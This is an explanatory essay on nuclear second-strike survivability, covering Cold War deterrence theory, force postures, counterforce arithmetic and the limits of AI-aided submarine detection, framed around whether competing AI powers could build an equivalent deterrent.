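# Survivable second-strike capability, and whether competing AI powers could have an equivalent

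## What a second strike is, and what a disarming attack must destroy

A second-strike capability is a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage that the attacker would not accept. It is central to nuclear deterrence, which means dissuading an enemy from attacking by ensuring that it would lose more than it could gain. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states had about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. All nine are modernising their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda list several reasons, from ageing hardware to lobbying, and suggest that the most important is each state's wish to keep a secure second strike as its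 adversaries' forces improve.

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have a hundred missiles in concrete silos and know where the other's silos are. Each missile carries several warheads, so either side could target all of the other's silos with only part of its force. If A fires at B's silos to try to destroy every missile before B can use it, A has launched a first strike, or disarming strike. An attack on the enemy's weapons is called a counterforce attack. If it works, B cannot retaliate, while A still has missiles left to threaten B's cities and factories. An attack on cities and industry is called a countervalue attack. Retaliatory threats often take this form because a few missiles are enough to ruin a few cities.

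If B also has a missile-armed submarine somewhere at sea, A's strike may still destroy all hundred silos, but B can destroy A's largest cities in return. B then has a second-strike capability, even if it is left with only a small fraction of A's weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a first strike under such conditions would be suicidal.

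The submarine also reduces the incentive to fire first. With silos alone, the side that shoots first may win and the other may lose everything. A's leaders then have a reason to shoot even if they would prefer peace, and they know that B's leaders do too. If both sides have submarines that the other cannot find, waiting is much less dangerous. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when war looks likely, and real nuclear forces can undermine it. As Kristensen and Korda point out, one missile with multiple warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders who rely on silos may come under pressure in a crisis to fire before they lose them.

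### Silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers

A silo is a vertical shaft of reinforced concrete with a heavy lid, hard enough that an attacker has to land a warhead very close to destroy it. However, it cannot move, and nobody can hide it for long. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, could tell from commercial satellite images that, as of March 2026, upgrade work had not begun on two silos in one Russian missile field. The number of silos therefore matters as well as their hardness. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, the US Air Force has 400 missiles in silos and keeps another 50 silos ready to receive stored missiles, so a cautious attacker would have to target all 450.

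*America's Strategic Deterrent*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours a larger US arsenal, argues that these silos protect the rest of the force too. Without them, an enemy could use relatively few weapons to destroy a large share of American weapons by hitting bombers and submarines at their bases. This is true of aircraft on the ground and submarines in port, but not of submarines already on patrol.

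A mobile launcher is a large vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. It has little armour compared with a silo and survives by moving and hiding, for example in tunnels or under bridges or netting. In its garrison, it is an easy target because its location is known. Russia and China rely on these vehicles. The United States has none, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told 80,000 Hours that Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their roads.

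Ballistic missile submarines depend on concealment. They can stay underwater for months, and seawater blocks the radar that finds ships and aircraft. American patrols last 77 days on average, and one in 2014 lasted 140. Most strategists regard these submarines as the part of a nuclear force most likely to survive an attack, although they too are exposed when they return to port.

Bombers are the least protected of the four if they stay at their bases, so their defence is to leave early. During the Cold War the United States kept bombers on strip alert, ready to take off before incoming missiles could reach the base. US bombers now carry no nuclear weapons in normal times, but their crews practise scattering to small airfields, some of them in Canada, so that an attacker would have more places to hit. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to attack aircraft parked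 at five Russian air bases. Kristensen and colleagues confirmed from satellite images that the drones destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, roughly a tenth of Russia's heavy bomber fleet.

### Peacetime and raised alert

The same weapon can be easy or very hard to destroy depending on its alert level. In peacetime, many submarines are in port, most mobile launchers may be in their garages, and some warheads are stored many hours from any missile. When a government raises the alert, crews take submarines to sea, drive launchers out of garrison or load weapons onto aircraft. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 of the 4,012 warheads deployed with missiles and aircraft in January 2026 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all belonged to Russia and the United States.

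The table below shows the peacetime forces of five states, counting only launchers for missiles of intercontinental range. The Russian figures are totals calculated from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), and the Chinese launcher figures come from *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). Both papers are by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, which also produced the American estimates.

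| State | Ballistic missile submarines | Usual availability of submarines | Mobile launchers | Silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8–10 at sea, of which 4–5 on "hard alert" in their patrol areas | 0 | 450, with 400 missiles |
| Russia | 13 | about 11 not in overhaul | 198 | 126 with missiles |
| China | 6 | one on near-continuous patrol | about 132 | about 343, many of them perhaps empty |
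| Britain | 4 | at least one always on patrol | 0 | 0 |
| France | 4 | at least one always on patrol | 0 | 0 |

The American figure may be slightly high. Kristensen and colleagues also give 30 to 36 patrols a year, which at 77 days each means six to eight boats are on patrol at any moment. Another four or five could reach full alert within hours or days.

For Russia, the table gives the size of the force, which is an upper limit on how much of it is out of an attacker's reach at a given time. It includes submarines that are in port but not in overhaul, and it counts mobile launchers whether they are in a forest or in a garage. The number of mobile launchers is fairly firm. *Current status*, a running tally on a website about Russian strategic forces, also lists 198, though it lists 112 missiles in silos where the other count has 126. Russia can offset some of its exposure to attack because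 it keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes.

China's arsenal is the hardest to assess. *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (2026) explains that the estimate of 28 launchers for the DF-41, China's newest operational mobile missile, is based on the number of garages at the bases. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The US Defense Department believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, which have room for about 320.

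Where the warheads are matters more than any of these numbers. Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads were with operational forces in January 2026, and the rest were in storage. According to a study by a US Air Force institute, reported in March by The Washington Times (2026), in a crisis a central depot at Baoji would send warheads by rail or road, and sometimes by air, to six other bases and from there to the missile brigades. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore face a much smaller Chinese force than an attack after a week of tension. But the transfer would take time, and an enemy who noticed it could mistake it for preparation to attack.

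Britain and France have so few submarines that they must rely on constant patrol. Britain has promised to keep at least one boat at sea at all times, and France follows the same practice. British overhauls have run so late that patrols now reportedly last 150 to 200 days, up from 60 to 70 in the 1970s, and Kristensen and Korda connect the strain with operating errors and accidents. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, but all its ballistic missiles are on submarines, and Kristensen and Korda count some of its ballistic missile warheads as being on high alert.

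### What the attacker must do at once

A state that wanted to disarm a well-armed rival would have to do four things in the same short period:

- find every hidden weapon, which means the submarines at sea and the launchers out of garrison, and keep track of each until something arrives to destroy it;
- destroy the fixed targets, such as silos, air bases, submarine piers and warhead stores, before the victim can empty them;
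- prevent launch on warning, the firing of missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack and before the attack lands;
- stop whatever the victim still manages to fire, by means of missile defence.

Launch on warning explains much of the time pressure. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, give a simplified account of how a defender uses that time. Satellites and radars detect the launch, other systems combine their reports into a single picture, and commanders weigh the possible responses. If the leader orders a launch quickly enough, the attacker's warheads fall on empty silos. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack first among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. China is still developing its early-warning system. An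 attacker can try to prevent a launch on warning by firing from close by, which shortens the flight, or by cutting the links between sensors, leaders and forces.

The tasks interfere with one another. Sinking a submarine an hour before the main attack could alert every other crew, but waiting until the missiles land gives the submarine an hour to slip away. Success at one task can also make up for partial failure at another. If a defence reliably stopped ten warheads, the attacker could afford to miss ten. But that margin is small, because one American submarine carries about 90 warheads on average. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that getting much better at tracking submarines is not enough, because the attacker has to account for every submarine, mobile launcher and silo. The attacker also has to be confident of this beforehand, and no government can rehearse the whole attack against a real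 opponent.

### Weights, compute and distributed AI

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and suitable machines can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Running it takes compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. The weights are easy to move and copy, but a large data centre is about as hard to hide as an air base.

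Developers use compute both to train models and to run them. In training, a developer passes very large quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights over and over, which for the largest models can occupy tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished weights to do work. One copy needs a tiny fraction of the chips that training needed, but a state that wants a million copies at work needs large data centres again. An attack on a data centre could therefore halt a training run while the weights of earlier models survive elsewhere, and an owner with weights but no chips has a file it cannot use. "Distributed AI" here means that several competing states, firms or coalitions hold advanced AI and none of them is dominant. (Engineers also use the phrase for one computation spread across many machines, which is a separate matter.)

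In both the nuclear and AI cases, the question is whether an actor without supremacy can make attacking it too harmful to the attacker. Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours the example of Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of the American one and whose conventional forces are far weaker. Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow on the matters Moscow cares about enough, because pressing too hard risks nuclear war. If Russia's second strike survives advances in AI, the leverage America gains from a lead in AI will be limited in much the same way. If it does not, Russia would need some other way to deter. States and firms that compete in AI without nuclear weapons already lack a nuclear deterrent. They cannot simply reproduce one with AI, because a surviving missile can carry out the retaliation itself, whereas a surviving copy of a model's weights does no damage until its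 owner finds machines to run it and a target it can harm.

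## Why surviving weapons mattered more than equal numbers

By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and most Western commentators assumed that starting a war between them would be suicidal. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought they had overlooked what the attacker would target. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a surprise Soviet attack would target American bombers and missiles before anyone could launch them. Matching the Soviet arsenal weapon for weapon would therefore not ensure that the United States could retaliate. It had to count the weapons it would have left after an attack, and Wohlstetter called the ability to retaliate with those weapons a capability to "strike second".

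The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, attacking would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that this was true only if the ten bombers reached their targets. He estimated that even if the Air Force put the bombers at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack was about one in a million.

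A much larger but badly protected force could fail in the same way. One old atomic bomb dropped on a crowded air base could destroy many modern jets. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while the Soviet missile that could destroy it cost perhaps $16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at around ten to one, so a defender who relied on buying more bombers would run out of money first.

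Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror" listed six hurdles for any retaliatory weapon. It has to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to fire, have the range to reach enemy territory, get past air and missile defences, and destroy its target in spite of shelters or evacuation. A weapon that is good at one may be poor at another. Submarines with Polaris missiles, then in development, were expected to survive an attack well, but their commanders might never receive the order to fire. If a weapon had an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, and the risks were independent, it would complete its mission only about a third of the time.

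Wohlstetter's argument appealed both to people who wanted a bigger force and to people who wanted a better protected one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on his paper, accepted that deterrence rests on the weapons that would be left after an attack and concluded that American strength must be overwhelming.

### The fear of being attacked first

The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling asked how exposed weapons affect two governments that would both prefer peace. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) compares them to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet on the stairs. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

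Schelling turned this into a game. The table shows what one side receives, and the other side's results mirror it.

| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **This side attacks** | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best result for both sides, so two calm governments would wait. Schelling then gave each side some probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, a mistake or an accident. If that probability is 20% for both, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both still wait. At 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

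In this model, each side attacks once it thinks the chance of an unprovoked attack by the other has reached 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack and peace is worth 1. That threshold is 50% when h is 0.5 and 10% when h is 0.9. Schelling wanted to see whether each side's fear would feed the other's and gradually raise the danger. In this version, the danger instead either stayed at its original level or jumped to certainty.

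Protecting weapons lowers h, because a surprise attack is worth much less if the victim can still retaliate. A state can therefore benefit from protection of its enemy's weapons as well as its own. Schelling compared the two governments to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. He accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, but thought Americans should perhaps also hope that no such methods existed.

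Schelling did not think equality would produce stability. The revolver made gunmen in the Old West equal, since either could kill the other, but it also gave each a reason to draw first. He wrote that for a country planning for an enemy attack, 200 safe bombers may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10% chance of surviving.

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, applied the same reasoning to his budget. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, compared the price of missiles in silos with the price of missiles on submarines, in millions of dollars over ten years for each thousand pounds of payload:

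| | In the inventory | On alert and reliable | Surviving a light Soviet attack | Surviving a heavy Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II (silos) | 4.5 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Polaris A-3 (submarines) | 14.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

A silo missile cost about a third as much as a submarine missile per missile owned, but about twice as much per missile left after a heavy attack. The jump from 6.2 to 62.0 implies that McNamara's staff expected such an attack to destroy nine-tenths of the silo missiles that were ready to fire. They assumed it would destroy none of the submarines on alert.

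### How much damage is enough

Surviving weapons deter only if they can do enough harm. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum of December 1964, McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much was enough. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing 55 million people and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society. He called the ability to do this after a surprise attack "assured destruction". Any further offensive weapons had to be justified by how much they would limit damage to the United States.

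Officials later used a lower threshold of killing 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period, which draws on a 1971 book by two former Pentagon analysts. The Pentagon estimated that 100 delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21% of the population and 72% of industry. The second hundred added much less damage than the first, but 200 warheads were enough to meet both parts of the threshold.

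This was a small number compared with the American arsenal. McNamara (1967) said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. (The industrial figure is low compared with the Pentagon's estimate for 100 warheads, so the two must come from different calculations.) On these numbers, the United States could have lost four-fifths of its alert weapons and still carried out the threat.

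McNamara also insisted that the enemy must believe in the American will to retaliate. A simple condition brings these requirements together. An attack is deterred if

p × w × D > G

where p is the chance that the victim's forces survive and get through, w is the chance that its leaders then use them, D is the damage they would do, and G is what the attacker expects to gain. All four are the attacker's own estimates, with D and G on the same scale of value. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by disarming its rival and lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated. The threat deters if p × w is more than 1%. This is why a few surviving weapons may be enough, even if the attacker doubts that the victim would fire them.

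The condition is a simplification, because its terms can change together. A government that has lost most of its weapons but still has its cities might not retaliate, since the attacker could then destroy the cities too. So a strike that lowers p may also lower w. The attacker's gain, G, can change as well. Wohlstetter described deterrence as a matter of comparative risks, and pointed out that Soviet leaders might one day see a first strike as less dangerous than losing a war or waiting for an American attack. For a leader who believes an attack is coming anyway, G includes the harm he could avoid by firing first. He may also tolerate more damage than outsiders expect. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well.

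### Equal and unequal arsenals

Suppose the two rivals in the earlier case, each with 100 missiles in silos, put ten warheads on every missile. One side fires two warheads at each of the other's silos. If each warhead independently has a 90% chance of destroying its target, a silo survives only when both fail, which happens 1% of the time. The victim is left with about one missile. The attacker has used 20 missiles to deliver the 200 warheads and has 80 missiles left.

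Equal forces therefore give both governments a reason to fire first. The attacker still runs a serious risk, because the chance of destroying every missile is only 37% and one surviving missile can hit ten cities. But if the attacker aims three warheads at each silo, the chance of destroying every missile rises to 90%, and the attacker still has 70 missiles in reserve.

If each missile carried one warhead instead of ten, the two forces would still be equal, but the attacker would have to fire all 100 of its missiles to aim one warhead at each silo. Firing first would leave the attacker with no missiles and the victim with about ten.

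Suppose instead that one state has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 100, of which 40 are on submarines that the larger state cannot find. The larger state can destroy the 60 on land, but its hundreds of remaining warheads are no use against the submarines, whose 40 warheads could ruin its biggest cities. The smaller state cannot disarm the larger one either, if the larger arsenal is spread over many sites or is partly at sea. Neither gains by attacking, even though one has ten times as many warheads. Rivals that rely on protected forces can therefore tolerate inequality. This matters because parity cannot hold among three powers if each wants to match the other two combined.

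Numbers still matter when weapons are exposed. Schelling calculated how many missiles an attacker would need to cut its victim's force to fewer than 100, if each shot had an even chance of destroying one missile. It would need just over 200 against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Larger equal forces were therefore safer than small ones, because a state would need a much bigger lead before it could hope to disarm its rival. Schelling warned that this was too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race. The calculation also assumes that each missile carries one warhead. If each carries ten, a state with 800 missiles could disarm an equal rival by firing about 240 of them, less than a third of its force.

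### The difficulty of destroying everything

An attacker that must destroy every target is less likely to succeed than its average success rate suggests. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each target, and the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of targets. The table gives this probability for three success rates.

| Success rate per target | All of 10 destroyed | All of 100 destroyed | All of 300 destroyed |
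|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each target would leave five out of a hundred standing on average, and would destroy them all only about once in 170 tries. A small force is much less protected. If there were only ten targets, the same attacker would destroy them all about six times in ten.

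All of this assumes that each target's chance of survival is independent of the others', which may be badly wrong. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables many supposedly independent copies at once. A hundred launchers might depend on the same radio link, or a whole class of submarines might make the same telltale noise. In the extreme case, the targets either all survive or are all destroyed, so a 95% chance of destroying one is a 95% chance of destroying all hundred, and having more of them gives no protection. Even a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has a method that works against everything gives it at least a 10% chance of complete success, however many copies the defender builds.

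Wohlstetter worried that a small attack could disable many weapons at once. Destroying a few communication centres could leave many intact weapons without orders, and putting a squadron on one base made dozens of aircraft a single target. The usual remedy is to keep several kinds of weapon with different weaknesses.

The attacker's weapons may share a fault too. A faulty fuse design could ruin every warhead, and the attacker might not find out until it was too late. Some commentators have found this uncertainty reassuring, but Wohlstetter thought they had confused the defender's ignorance with the attacker's, because the attacker knows its own weapons better, can watch the defender for years and can choose to strike when the defence is weakest.

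### Superiority without protection

In earlier wars, a state protected its own people by defeating the enemy's army. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that this no longer works against an enemy with a secure second strike, because a state can be ahead by every military measure and still be unable to save its cities. He therefore expected the outcome of crises to depend on which side cared more about the dispute and would run greater risks over it. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, argued in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) that once two states have second-strike forces, there is little point in comparing the size of those forces.

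McNamara's estimates give some support to the view that surviving weapons mattered more than equal numbers. The United States was far ahead in the mid-1960s. His memorandum for the 1968 budget counted 934 American intercontinental missiles in 1966 against 310 to 364 Soviet ones, and 512 missile launchers on submarines against 121 to 136. His staff nevertheless estimated that a Soviet attack on military and urban targets in 1971 would kill 30 to 45% of Americans, and that if the United States struck first, Soviet retaliation would still kill 28%. With a population of about 200 million, striking first would have saved between 4 million and 34 million American lives, but 56 million Americans would still have died in a war their country had started.

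The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual historical test. The United States then had about 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union a little over 3,000. The Americans had thousands of weapons that could reach Soviet territory, while the Soviets had a few hundred that could reach the United States. When Soviet missiles appeared in Cuba, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike or an invasion. Moscow withdrew the missiles, Washington promised not to invade Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were among the weapons Wohlstetter had criticised in 1958 for being so close to the Soviet Union that they were unlikely to survive an attack.

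Six of Kennedy's senior advisers, including McNamara, wrote in 1982 that American nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor in the Cuban missile crisis. In their account, the danger that even a few Soviet warheads might get through made both leaders cautious, and the Americans prevailed because they had stronger conventional forces around Cuba. The Soviet long-range force was small and slow to fire, so its ability to strike back after an attack was doubtful at best. If it deterred Kennedy, retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attacker. But the advisers were defending their own conduct twenty years later, and the Soviet Union, which had fewer nuclear weapons, made the larger public concession. It is hard to tell from this one crisis how much of that was due to the nuclear balance.

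China had a far smaller force than either superpower for decades. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and McNamara's staff did not expect it to have an intercontinental missile before the mid-1970s. They thought the US Navy would have time to sink the one Chinese submarine designed for ballistic missiles, because it would have needed 40 to 45 days to reach the United States. China deployed missiles that could reach the American mainland in the early 1980s, but it built only a few, and they needed lengthy fuelling before launch.

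In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argue that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons mainly as a means of deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats, and believed that a small number would be enough. Assured retaliation, as they use the term, relies on enough weapons surviving an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return, whatever the ratio between the arsenals. They attribute the small size of China's arsenal partly to this strategic thinking and partly to political upheaval and a lack of technical expertise.

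Nobody launched a nuclear attack on China in all that time, even in 1969, when China fought the Soviet Union along their border and Soviet officials hinted at strikes on its nuclear sites. This is only weak evidence that a few weapons deter. Attacking China would have had serious consequences for the attacker even if China had had no nuclear weapons, and for much of the period China could hardly have counted on its force surviving. China has since built mobile launchers, submarines and hundreds of silos, which suggests that its leaders no longer think a handful of exposed missiles is enough.

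### Objections from the Cold War record

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a larger arsenal still helps. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he compared 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He reasons that a leader whose country would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one. McNamara's estimates show that such a difference can amount to 34 million lives, even in a war that kills 56 million.

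The finding has two weaknesses. The 52 pairings come from a much smaller number of crises, so they are not separate tests, and the state with more warheads often also had stronger conventional forces or more at stake, as the United States did in Cuba. Kroenig's claim is about who backs down in a dispute. A larger arsenal could give a state some bargaining power without giving it any prospect of disarming its opponent, so the case for survivable weapons could still hold if he is right.

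In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green use interviews and declassified documents to argue that American intelligence had considerable success in tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that scholars had greatly overrated how well such weapons could hide. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Green adds that American leaders kept looking for an advantage through better technology, rather than behaving as if they were in a permanent stalemate. They even used arms control to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was strong.

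Documents from McNamara's time support part of this. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified American records, concludes that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought a strategic advantage. McNamara considered what would happen if Moscow spent heavily on missile defence and on large, accurate missiles instead of protecting its force. He wrote that a cautious Soviet planner might then calculate that the Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike would kill fewer than 10% of Americans. Moscow therefore had to keep spending to maintain a secure second strike.

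Both governments continued to compete over whether the second strike would survive, as one would expect if their leaders thought survival mattered more than the totals. McNamara noticed that the Soviets were putting their new SS-11 missiles in hardened silos spread far apart, and took this as a sign that they feared an American first strike. He expected the same reaction to missile defence, and in the speech recorded in the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he predicted that if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviets would enlarge their offensive force enough to cancel it out.

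Green and Long argue more convincingly that this survival was never guaranteed. But tracking many submarines falls well short of disarming the Soviet Union. American leaders never tried to disarm it, and it is unclear from the record whether this was because they expected to fail or because they did not want to start a nuclear war.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that improved accuracy has made a disarming first strike more feasible. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), whose title refers to mutual assured destruction, they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's forces at their peacetime level of alert. They found that the attack would have a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. Russia's force had shrunk badly by then, and few of its submarines or mobile launchers were out of port or garrison. The result also depended on Russia not launching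 on warning. It would not apply in a crisis in which Russia had dispersed its forces, and Russia has modernised them since.

Their later article, *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argues more generally that improved accuracy has made hardened targets easier to destroy. If each warhead has a 60% chance of destroying a silo, firing two at each of 100 silos would leave about 16 intact. At 90%, about one would survive. Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads, which would kill fewer civilians and might make a strike seem more acceptable to the government considering it. Reinforcing silos with concrete provides limited protection, because a silo cannot survive inside the crater. Accuracy alone does not threaten hidden submarines and mobile launchers, but Lieber and Press contend that improved sensors are now making these easier to find.

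## Whether AI can find ballistic missile submarines

To destroy a submarine at sea, an attacker must detect that something is there, work out roughly where it is, and identify it as a ballistic missile submarine rather than a trawler, a whale or an attack submarine (a type that hunts ships and other submarines). The attacker must then track the submarine, updating its estimated position, and get a weapon there before the submarine moves away. AI might make one of these steps much easier and leave the others as hard as before.

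### The arithmetic of search

Suppose an attacker loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots, or 5 nautical miles an hour (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). An hour later the submarine is somewhere within 5 nautical miles of its last known position. After a day it is within 120 nautical miles, in an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles. The area grows with the square of the time since contact was lost.

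The table shows the smallest number of nuclear weapons that could cover this area if each weapon destroys any submarine within 1 or 3 nautical miles. Both distances are assumptions, since the real distance depends on the size of the explosion, the depth of the water and the strength of the hull. An attacker would need more weapons than this, because the circles they cover leave gaps unless they overlap.

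| Time since last contact | Farthest the submarine can be | Area to cover (square nautical miles) | Weapons, lethal radius of 1 nautical mile | Weapons, lethal radius of 3 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.5 nautical miles | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 5 nautical miles | 79 | 25 | 3 |
| 6 hours | 30 nautical miles | 2,800 | 900 | 100 |
| 24 hours | 120 nautical miles | 45,000 | 14,400 | 1,600 |

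With the smaller radius, covering a single submarine a day after it was located would take more warheads than all nine nuclear states own, so a day-old position is almost useless. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an attacker who knew the submarine's position at launch might need only a few warheads. Tracking the submarine continuously, with a delay of a few minutes, would therefore give the attacker most of what it needs.

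If the attacker has no recent position, it has to search. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, sets out the arithmetic in a paper on the American, Russian and Chinese fleets, Stefanick (2025), *Undersea nuclear forces*. Searching for a stationary target is like mowing a lawn, and the searcher is certain to find it once it has covered the whole area. A moving submarine can wander into a strip that the searcher has already covered. If T is the time needed to cover the area once, the chance of finding the submarine by time t is roughly

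P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

This reaches 95% only after about three times T, 99% after more than four times T, and never 100%.

Stefanick applies this to an American hunt for five Russian or five Chinese submarines in about 3 million square kilometres of sea. The assumptions favour the United States, which sends ten attack submarines, a fifth of its fleet, and knows which fifth of the area each target is in. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour, detects everything within 10 kilometres, never has a false alarm and meets no opposition. Covering the area once would take 63 days, and reaching a 95% chance of finding any given target would take about 180. The chance of having found all five would be about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180.

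American submarines patrol an area at least ten times as large, so the same search would take about five years, far longer than any patrol.

### Passive sonar and machine learning

Sound is the main means of finding submarines because it travels a long way through seawater, whereas light and most radio waves fade quickly. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It works even against a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not give the searcher away. It works in these steps:

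1. A line of underwater microphones, called hydrophones, records the sea. The recording mixes noise from the submarine's machinery, its propeller and the water flowing past its hull with noise from waves, rain, animals and ships.
2. A computer adds the microphones' signals together with small time delays, so that sound from one direction reinforces itself and sound from elsewhere partly cancels out. It repeats this for every direction.
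3. The computer splits the sound from each direction into frequencies and averages it over time. Pumps and turbines turn at steady speeds and produce steady tones, which stand out more clearly the longer the average runs.
4. A detection program compares the result with a threshold and reports a contact if the sound is strong enough.
5. An operator or a program compares the contact with known sounds to decide what it is.
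6. Passive sonar gives a direction but not a reliable distance, so the searcher has to manoeuvre, or combine directions from several places, to estimate a position.
7. A tracking program links successive contacts into a path.

Machine learning can help from the third step onwards. Developers can train a neural network on recordings with known sources to pick out patterns that an operator or an older program would miss. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the AUKUS alliance of Australia, Britain and the United States planned to use AI on the P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from sonar buoys. AI could also improve estimates of where a submarine has gone. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, describes a method in which analysts simulate many possible paths, give each one a probability and revise the probabilities with each new signal.

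The threshold in the fourth step limits what any program can do. If operators set it high, they miss quiet submarines, and if they set it low, ordinary noise sets off false alarms. A search of a large area can involve millions of these decisions every hour. At a million decisions an hour, a program that mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 decisions produces 240 false alarms a day. Stefanick points out that a tracking program can link false contacts into plausible paths of submarines that do not exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, the program can lose the real submarine, even with unlimited computing power.

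Suppose AI nevertheless improves detection by 6 decibels without increasing false alarms. Decibels are logarithmic, so this means the sonar can pick up a sound a quarter as strong as before. How much its range increases depends on how sound spreads. In deep water near the source, sound spreads in all directions like a growing sphere. Its intensity is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so the range doubles. When the surface and the seabed confine the sound, it spreads more like a widening cylinder. Its intensity is then inversely proportional to the distance, so the range quadruples. These are upper limits, because seawater absorbs some of the sound and the seabed scatters and absorbs more.

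In the American hunt above, doubling the detection range would cut the time needed for a 95% chance of success from about 180 days to 90, and quadrupling it would cut the time to 45. Both would be large improvements, but neither would come close to making it possible to disarm an enemy within hours. Cutting the search to a week would require a range of about 260 kilometres instead of 10. With spherical spreading, that would take a gain of 28 decibels, which means hearing a sound more than 600 times weaker. With cylindrical spreading, it would take 14 decibels.

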